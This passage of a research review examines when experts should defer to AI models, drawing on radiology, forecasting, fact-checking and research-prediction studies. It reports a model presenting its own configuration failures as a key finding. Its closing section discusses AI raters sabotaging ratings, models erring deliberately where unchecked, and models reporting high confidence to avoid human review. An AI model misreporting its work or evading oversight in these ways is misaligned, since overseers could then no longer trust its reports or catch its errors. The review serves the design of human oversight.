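| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel review result has a simpler explanation. Someone who is right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake is barely better than a coin flip, so they have little to add to the AI's answer and can easily overrule a correct one.

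Language models beat the experts on BrainBench, and fine-tuned models beat the editors at placing research ideas. If the pattern carries over, scientists who see such a model's answers will do better than they would alone but worse than the model alone. Combining the two may work better for writing a referee report than for making a prediction. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27) and slightly better on tasks that involved creating something (+0.19), though the second figure could be noise.

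### Newer systems, and people who get feedback

Most of these experiments used AI that wasn't generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers), and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

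The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The agents may also have made mistakes, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction. Human-AI combinations did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

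Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They went back to the original 74 studies and found that participants typically judged about 30 items in one session and never learned which answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback, and this seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers:

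| AI explanations | Results | Hedges' g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

This could be why explanations seemed useless on average. They may help only people who can find out when a convincing explanation was wrong.

The positive figure is uncertain, however, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), which reported the work's publication in October 2026, also lists the work's relevance to language models as an open question.

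Feedback is especially hard to get in science. A forecaster may wait years for a replication, and an editor may never learn whether a rejected idea was good. Scientists could practise on experiments with known results, such as those in the BrainBench abstracts, and see the right answer after each one. No one seems to have tested whether this makes them better at using a model.

### Giving the model the wrong weight

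*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study of how experts use a model's answer. In it, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. For some readings, they also had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not receive. The researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

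The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. It also made uncertain radiologists more accurate, and those already confident that the condition was absent less accurate.

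Some radiologists had read the same patient both with and without the AI, which allowed Agarwal and colleagues to estimate how much weight they gave each source:

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × (log-odds without AI) + 0.26 × (evidence from AI)

Log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times as likely its estimate is when the condition is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both weights should be 1.

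Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and the AI's estimate is nine times more likely if the condition is present than if it is absent. The radiologist should move to 90% if they give the AI's estimate full weight, but they move only to 64% if they give it a weight of 0.26.

Giving the AI's answer too little weight wastes information, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm. Someone who adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough changes their decision only when a full adjustment would also have changed it. So the radiologists must also have been making another kind of mistake.

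Giving a model's answer too much weight can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. The drop shows that bad advice can lead to worse decisions. It doesn't show that the clinicians trusted the AI more than its overall record justified, because anyone who gives a model any weight will do worse on the cases it gets wrong.

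### Counting the same evidence twice

The other mistake is to treat the model's answer as independent evidence when it rests on information the expert has already used. Economists call this correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues study it in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). A news item from MIT, Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (November 30, 2026), covers the paper.

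One model treats what the person and the AI each know as a collection of clues, and defines the overlap λ as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the two are equally well informed, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the right way to combine their judgments is to add their log-odds and multiply the sum by 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose an expert and a model each think there is an 80% chance that an experiment will work. Those are odds of 4 to 1. Someone who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds, gets 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. The correct answer depends on the overlap:

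| Share of the model's evidence that the expert already has | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Half | 86% |
| Four-fifths | 82% |
| All | 80% |

If the expert and the model both rely mostly on the same few papers, the model's agreement should barely raise the expert's confidence. A scientist who skips an experiment only when at least 90% sure of the result would wrongly skip this one in every row but the first.

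Double counting harms yes-or-no answers less than it harms probabilities. In the example, the expert says yes whether the probability is 82% or 94%. Accuracy falls when one judge is weaker and mostly repeats the other. For instance, an expert who is right 76% of the time drops to 75.3% after double counting a model that is right 69% of the time and has a 90% overlap with the expert. In the formulas that Kong and colleagues use, double counting alone never makes a pair more than about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its better member. The larger danger is overconfidence, which matters whenever someone acts only if the probability is above a high threshold.

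The radiologists seem to have made a version of this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In the model that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap. Ignoring the overlap can move someone's beliefs in the wrong direction, so the two errors don't simply cancel out.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. After looking at a patient's X-ray, a radiologist puts the probability of the condition at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the 10% base rate. A radiologist with the weights estimated above would therefore raise their estimate to 67%. But the AI's lower estimate comes from the same X-ray, so it suggests that the radiologist may have read too much into the image. If the two are equally accurate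 and share four-fifths of their evidence, the correct probability is about 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI made their estimates less accurate. In another quarter of readings, ignoring the overlap would move them the right way without overshooting, and there the AI made their estimates more accurate. Across all readings, the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

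### What the MIT data show

The MIT paper's evidence for double counting is weaker than the news item suggests. Kong and colleagues tested their model on existing data from 315 crowd workers, who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer, saw one from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b (a small Meta model), and then gave a final answer.

Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. They reached 85.1% with GPT-4o, below the model's own 88.4%, and 79.5% with Llama, about the same as that model's 78.7%. They gave the AI's answers only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have.

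The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little shared evidence to count twice. The data rule out workers ignoring the overlap completely but provide little evidence of how far they allowed for it. Overlap was highest in maths, at about 20%. It could be much higher between a specialist and a model trained on the specialist's literature, but no one seems to have measured this.

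Another experiment suggests that agreement with an AI doesn't always make people more confident. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's classification. Those who already put the chance above about 62% hardly changed their estimates when the AI also classified the person as over 21. People who simply counted the same evidence twice would have become more confident.

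People judging strangers' ages changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a belief they held strongly. This could be a problem for complementarity, because the experts on BrainBench were most useful when they were very confident. If confident experts defer to a model that disagrees with them, they may discard the knowledge that makes them useful. But judging a stranger's age isn't much like judging an experiment in one's own field, so this needs to be tested with scientists.

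### A chatbot for forecasting a behavioural study

The most direct test in scientific forecasting is a 2023 experiment by Lippert and colleagues, whose comparison of GPT-4 with 119 experts appeared in an earlier section. They asked 223 participants, mostly students at the University of Auckland, to forecast 24 effects from the same study of how people react to anger at work. Participants had 25 minutes to forecast unaided, then another 25 to revise their forecasts using either a GPT-4 chatbot or ordinary web searches.

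The table gives the median of each forecaster's mean squared error:

| Forecaster | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the chatbot | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Participants with web search | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 alone, one attempt | 0.09 | – |
| Experts, individually | 0.09 | – |

The improvement was statistically significant in the chatbot group but not in the web group. However, the difference between the two improvements was not significant (p = 0.11), so the chatbot may have been no better than a search engine.

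The chatbot users also ended up far behind GPT-4. They could ask it anything, and some may never have asked for a forecast. They would have done better by averaging their first forecasts with GPT-4's. The squared error of an average of two forecasts can't exceed the average of their squared errors. GPT-4's forecasts, averaged over 50 attempts, had a squared error of 0.03, so averaging them with the typical participant's first forecast would have given an error of at most 0.15, compared with the 0.23 that participants reached. That average might still have been worse than GPT-4 alone, so this doesn't establish complementarity.

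When Lippert and colleagues averaged the first forecasts of the students in the chatbot group, the averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4. With only 24 effects, that difference is too small to separate the two. After the students revised their forecasts, their pooled error fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but the correlation stayed at 0.92. So the students as a group already had the pattern of effects about right, and the chatbot mainly helped them estimate the size of the effects. Rescaling their forecasts using past results might have done the same.

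Lippert and colleagues left open whether experts would benefit from a chatbot, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with experts or with a newer model.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

One way to protect the expert's contribution is to record their judgment before they see the model's, and then let a formula combine the two. The radiology data show what this could achieve. The measure here is the chance that a case with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5:

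| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.85 |
| Formula combining the AI with the radiologist's unaided estimate | 0.88 |

The formula beat the AI, even though the AI was better than most of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists the AI's estimates, however, produced no gain on average. Some of the formula's advantage over the AI probably came from the clinical history, which the radiologists had seen and the AI hadn't. Some may also come from habits that the radiologists share with the five specialists who set the right answers, which would make the radiologists look more informative than they are.

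The regression on BrainBench also benefited from the answers of experts who never saw the models' answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result from simulations that combined diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. The advantage was clearest for open-ended questions with many possible answers.

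Recording the expert's judgment first keeps it free of the model's influence, so that a formula can use it, but this isn't enough by itself. The crowd workers and the Auckland students all answered before they saw the AI's output, and those who worked with GPT-4o or GPT-4 still did worse than the model.

Formulas can also do worse than people. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that, whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question over repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's answer and notice bad reasoning. The rule also had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because calculating a model's accuracy on a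 question requires knowing the right answer.

Fitting a formula requires past items with known answers, and using one may change how experts behave. Agarwal and colleagues note that people might report their beliefs strategically if they knew a formula would adjust their reports. For example, an editor who expected the formula to halve their influence could exaggerate every rating, which would make the fitted weights wrong.

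### Choosing when to show the answer

Another approach is to show people the model's answer only when it is likely to help. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol have also called for a clear separation of roles. The proposal fits the radiology data but is partly based on them, so it needs testing on new cases.

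Withholding answers also has risks. In the experiment on clinicians' treatment decisions, hiding the inaccurate predictions raised accuracy from 50% to 55%, still below the 62% that clinicians achieved alone. Clinicians also missed more patients who needed treatment, possibly because they took the absence of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

It is also hard to tell in advance who should see the model's answers. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict who would benefit.

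A research group could find out what works for its own forecasts with little effort. Each scientist would record a probability, read the model's answer and reasoning, and then record a second probability. Once the results came in, the group could compare the accuracy of the second probabilities with that of a formula that used only the first probabilities and the model's. If the scientists did better than the formula, they would be getting information from the model's reasoning that its probability alone doesn't convey. If they did worse, the group could use the formula and still show the scientists how each forecast turned out, feedback that most of these experiments left out.

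## Should complementarity or superiority decide when to defer?

A research group can measure how accurate its scientists and a model are by recording their forecasts and the eventual results. It then has to decide how far to defer to the model. Full deference means accepting the model's answer on every item. Partial deference means either accepting the model's answer on some items and leaving the rest to people, or giving it some weight alongside people's answers on every item.

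### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is superiority, under which people defer to the model if it is more accurate than they are on average. This requires knowing only the average accuracy of each, and it is the right rule when nothing indicates which items the model gets wrong. It also avoids the common failure described in the previous section, in which people see a better model's answer and still end up less accurate than the model.

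Under the complementarity criterion, the model's answer gets weight if the combined judgment beats both the model and the expert. The best argument for this criterion is that a group with both answers doesn't have to pick one. The second answer only has to add information, and a judge who is worse on average can still provide it, as Yáñez and colleagues found with neuroscientists and Llama 2.

The third criterion is to give each item to whichever judge has the lower expected loss on it. It is most useful when the model is strong on some kinds of item and weak on others. The criterion also suits cases where a few mistakes would be very serious, because the loss can give those mistakes more weight.

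The most cautious criterion is to use the model only where a gain is guaranteed for every plausible level of model quality. Byun and Wilder's condition on the two forecasters' shared noise is a version of this. The criterion is best suited to a new model in a new field, where nobody has yet checked the model's forecasts against results. However, people who follow it will sometimes reject a model that would have helped them.

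### Deferring item by item

Computer scientists call the third approach learning to defer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite work by David Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) as its foundations. The system learns from past items when to answer by itself and when to pass an item to a person. In general terms, it tries to minimise the average over all items of

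(1 − s(x)) × L_model(x) + s(x) × (L_expert(x) + c)

Here s(x) is 1 if item x goes to the expert and 0 if the model decides it. L is the loss from each judge's answer, and c is the cost of the expert's time in the same units. Since each item adds its own term to the average, the best policy is to send an item to the expert when

expected L_model(x) − expected L_expert(x) > c

If all mistakes are equally bad, this reduces to asking the expert about an item when the expected gain in accuracy on it, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds the cost of the expert's time.

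The formula treats the expert as a replacement for the model, but it is often better to keep the model's answer and get the expert's as well. In the worked example in the first section, the model was right 65% of the time on the half of the items where it was unsure. If the expert's confidence is unrelated to the model's, the expert also averages 65% on these items, with 80% when confident and 50% when not. Handing them all to the expert therefore gains nothing, but using the expert's answer when the expert is confident and the model's otherwise raises accuracy to 72.5%.

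The routing rule should therefore use the gain in the final judgment, which is 7.5 points here. If a right answer is worth $1,000, consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expert charges less than $75. Where the model is confident, the expert's answer never changes the decision, so it isn't worth paying for.

Jain and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, tested a simple version of item-by-item deferral. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. Crowd workers judged the same sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote replaced its answer.

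| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Workers alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with workers deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The workers got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did. At their average speed of 25 ratings an hour, judging those 280 would take about 61 hours, or about two hours for each extra right answer. Having them judge every sentence would take about 420 hours and produce worse results than the AI alone.

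In the last row, the workers saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The AI in that experiment was seven points more accurate than the workers' majority vote, but always deferring to it would have lost the gain from the 280 sentences. Superiority alone therefore does not justify full deference.

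Deferring to a model on some cases doesn't require it to be better overall either. The fine-tuned models were right about research ideas 94.6% of the time on the tenth of judgments they were most confident in. Suppose a journal's editors were right 80% of the time and such a model only 70%, but the model was right 95% of the time on its most confident tenth. If the editors were also right 80% of the time on that tenth, leaving it to the model would raise overall accuracy to 81.5% and save a tenth of the editors' time.

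Average accuracy can also hide rare, serious errors. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 items and an expert makes 100, with an ordinary mistake counting as a loss of 1. If five of the model's mistakes and one of the expert's are each 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the model's total loss is 545 and the expert's is 199. Deferring to the model would nearly triple the loss, even though the model is more accurate.

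Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a pattern like this in real judgments. They had crowd workers answer 3,957 questions, some of which asked whether a plan for an AI agent was safe. In one condition, a Gemini model split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. The workers' overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on detailed unsafe plans, accuracy was 84.9% with the help and 89.7% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish what caused the differences. But if the help caused them, and approving an unsafe plan is much worse than rejecting a safe one, the workers would have done better without it.

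### A combination that wins afterwards

Complementarity isn't enough to justify partial deference, because researchers can usually find some rule that would have beaten both judges on items whose answers they already know. Someone making a real decision has to choose the rule before knowing the answer. Jain and colleagues picked their 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little optimistic. They list this as a key limitation, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

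Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on separate training questions and got much worse results. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model, whichever was more accurate.

The theorem of Peng and colleagues, introduced in the first section, helps explain why choosing a rule in advance is hard. Without data on how the judges' answers relate to each other, a fixed rule for combining their probabilities can do worse than either judge, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

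Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Questions | Model's probability of yes | Expert's probability of yes | True answer | Model right | Expert right | More confident judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | Yes on all | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | No on all | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | No on all | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 40% | 40% | Yes on 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
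| **100** | | | | **75** | **75** | **70** |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. The answer is yes on 45 of the 50 questions to which the model gives a 90% chance of yes, and on 20 of the 50 to which it gives 40%. The same is true of the expert. Yet following the more confident judge gives 70% accuracy, worse than either alone. Averaging their probabilities does no better, because the average is 65% for yes on all ten disagreements, so it picks yes each time, as the more confident judge does.

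Someone with records of past disagreements would see that the answer was always no, and could reach 80%. The theorem therefore supports collecting data on both judges rather than deferring fully to one of them. Without such data, Peng and colleagues suggest giving one judge the final say and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. This is guaranteed to be safe only if the second judge is never wrong when certain, and few experts could meet that condition.

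A deferral rule that works on past items can also fail on new ones. Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that the expert's skill is fixed, but the individual accuracy of the crowd workers who judged Gemini's sentences rose with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%. Deferring to them on sentences where the AI had low confidence was still more accurate than using the AI alone. But the AI's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target". A group that changes its model, experts or research topic should check its rule again.

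### Nothing to add, or a poor rule?

When combining an expert with a strong model produces no gain, the expert may have nothing to add, or the rule may be bad at using what the expert knows. Shi and colleagues separate these possibilities with two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items that only the person gets right. The risk, R, is the share that only the model gets right. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, would beat the better of the two by

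min(Ω, R)

For unaided workers and a Claude Sonnet model, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. The model alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, so perfect routing would raise accuracy to 78.0%. The tested rules achieved almost none of that 12.7-point gain.

Some of Ω may come from lucky guesses, as with the journal editors, and no rule could use those, so this may not be entirely a problem with the rules.

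A better test is to group items on which the model gave the same answer with the same confidence, and check whether the expert's answer predicts which of them the model got right. If it doesn't in any group, the expert adds nothing to the model's stated answer and confidence. In the 100 questions above, this test would show that the expert is useful, because when the model gives 90%, the answer is yes exactly when the expert agrees. Peng and colleagues describe a related method by Rohan Alur and colleagues (2024), which looks for inputs that one judge can't tell apart and uses the other judge's answers to separate them.

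The expert's answer might also be informative without changing which answer is best. If a model gives its answer a 95% probability and an expert's disagreement should lower that to 80%, the model's answer is still the most likely one. The expert improves the probability estimate but not accuracy, which still helps someone who acts only when at least 90% sure.

Shi and colleagues' results seem to be due more to weak confidence signals than to a badly chosen formula. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73% and agreement among the workers scored 64% on the measure of discrimination used earlier, where chance is 50%. A logistic regression that used both sides' confidence did no better overall than picking the more confident side. Records of which kinds of question each side gets wrong might help more than another formula based on the same two numbers.

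If a stronger model leaves the expert with nothing to add on some items, then under the routing rule those items no longer need a second opinion. We should still check occasionally that the expert has nothing to add. If an expert judges 300 randomly chosen items with known answers and never corrects the model, we can be about 95% confident that the expert would correct it on fewer than 1% of similar items. Even corrections that rare could be worth having if the mistakes are serious enough.

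The model could change instead. Byun and Wilder suggest training and testing models for both accuracy and the ability to supply information that people lack.

### Predicting the results of AI research

AI researchers have to decide when to defer to AI in their own work, because language models can now predict which of two research ideas will perform better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. They counted an idea as better if it won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of relevant earlier papers. The fine-tuned model picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

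They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs on topics they knew:

| Judge | Right out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |

The majority vote did no better than a coin flip. Wen and colleagues chose the best experts after seeing the results, so the 60% figure is inflated. The system's lead of seven pairs out of 45 over the majority vote could be partly luck. The system also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen, but random guessing would do that well about one time in twelve.

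These results favour the system on the superiority criterion. They provide little evidence about complementarity, because Wen and colleagues didn't test a combined forecast. At best, a combined forecast would be right whenever either the system or the experts were right. But guessing alone would give the right answer in about eight of the 16 cases the system got wrong, so an upper bound of about 82% would be no evidence that the experts knew anything extra.

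Asking the experts could still be worthwhile under the routing rule. The five of them spent about 45 minutes per pair in total, while implementing one of the unpublished ideas took an average of 103 hours. If choosing the worse idea wastes that much time, consulting the experts saves time on average once it raises the chance of a right choice by more than 0.7 percentage points. A study would need many thousands of pairs to detect such a small gain. A small study that finds no complementarity is therefore weak evidence that experts aren't worth consulting, especially when consulting them takes much less time than running the experiment.

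Fine-tuning can also make this kind of prediction cheaper. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at comparing NLP ideas, but it didn't measure how much these models would help researchers choose what to work on.

Choosing between two ideas is only a small part of research, and a model that is better than humans at it may not be better at the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested.

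A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a model's rating of its own work would be a poor guide to when a person should step in.

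These tests measure how well models do research, not how well they judge it, and they didn't include human-AI teams. They do show why a group might defer on some tasks and not others. Epoch now partly automates one basic charting step, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Inventing new methods is much further from being automated. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the best attempts by recent models achieved only 15% of the improvement from a training technique invented by human researchers.

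### Judgments about alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. It often requires judging whether a system is deceiving its users, sabotaging a task or following the wrong goal. Jain and colleagues argue that combining people with AI should be a goal of what they call amplified oversight, in which people use AI to help supervise systems that may be more capable than humans.

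They give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate. First, people may still have useful skills that the AI lacks. Second, human values keep changing, and only people can confirm what they want. Third, an advanced AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. They also warn that if AI alone keeps beating human-AI teams, there will be little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. This warning is a good reason to want complementarity, but it isn't evidence that complementarity exists.

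All four criteria require some knowledge of how often the model is right, which is hard to get in alignment. An experiment eventually shows whose forecast was correct, but a successful deception may never be discovered. Even the guaranteed-gain criterion requires people to be sure of a minimum level of accuracy.

One reply is to build test cases with known answers, as in SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks in which an AI agent may be secretly pursuing a harmful side goal. Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used it, and their results were encouraging for complementarity. Xu and colleagues found that people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. In Shi and colleagues' data, deception tasks had a relatively large share of items that only people got right.

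Finding those items was harder. Two kinds of routing rule, one based on the consistency of the model's answers and the other on the content of the question, missed many of the same human corrections. Real deception may also look unlike any of the test cases, so a rule that worked on them could fail in practice.

A second difficulty is that the labels used to score predictions often come from people, who may make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the labels are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items, and a model trained on similar labels repeats every one of those mistakes. The model scores 100%, although it is actually right on only 90%. An expert who answers half of the mislabeled items and all of the others correctly is right on 95% and also scores 95%. The model appears five points better than the expert when it is five points worse, and a routing rule fitted to these labels would never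 consult the expert.

Shi and colleagues required labels to be at least 90% accurate. At that threshold, there could be nearly as many wrong labels as items that only people got right. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and doubt that there is a good way to get them for some moral questions.

Researchers can at least avoid making human errors more like the model's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, workers were right 36.7% of the time unaided, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw several candidate answers from a Sonnet model. Showing evidence without a verdict seems safer. On sentences that the fact-checking AI misjudged, individual workers were right 64.0% of the time with its evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be noise. Neither approach helps with mistakes that people and models both make without each other's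 advice, such as a false belief they learned from the same sources.

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of value, because human preferences determine the right answer. This argument is persuasive about what people want as a group, but less so about a single rater. A hurried rater can misjudge what they would want after thinking it over. A model might predict this more accurately, but checking its prediction would still require asking people who had taken the time to think.

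The hardest case is a model with its own aims, which could make deliberate mistakes where it expects nobody to check. Its accuracy on the items people check would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. Routing by confidence could make this worse, because the model could avoid human review of an item by reporting high confidence. Using a second model to check the first may help, but it could have similar blind spots, or similar aims if it comes from the same developer.

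People can also sabotage decisions, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, but institutions have much more experience of guarding against that. A more serious objection is that human checks might offer only false reassurance if people can't recognise a sophisticated deception. Sending them more items wouldn't help then, because they would first need better evidence or tests.

Where people can recognise the problem, they should check some items at random, including ones on which the model is confident. Suppose a model sabotages ten of 10,000 items. If people check a random 5%, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they check 20%, the chance is 89%. These figures assume that the model can't predict which items people will check.
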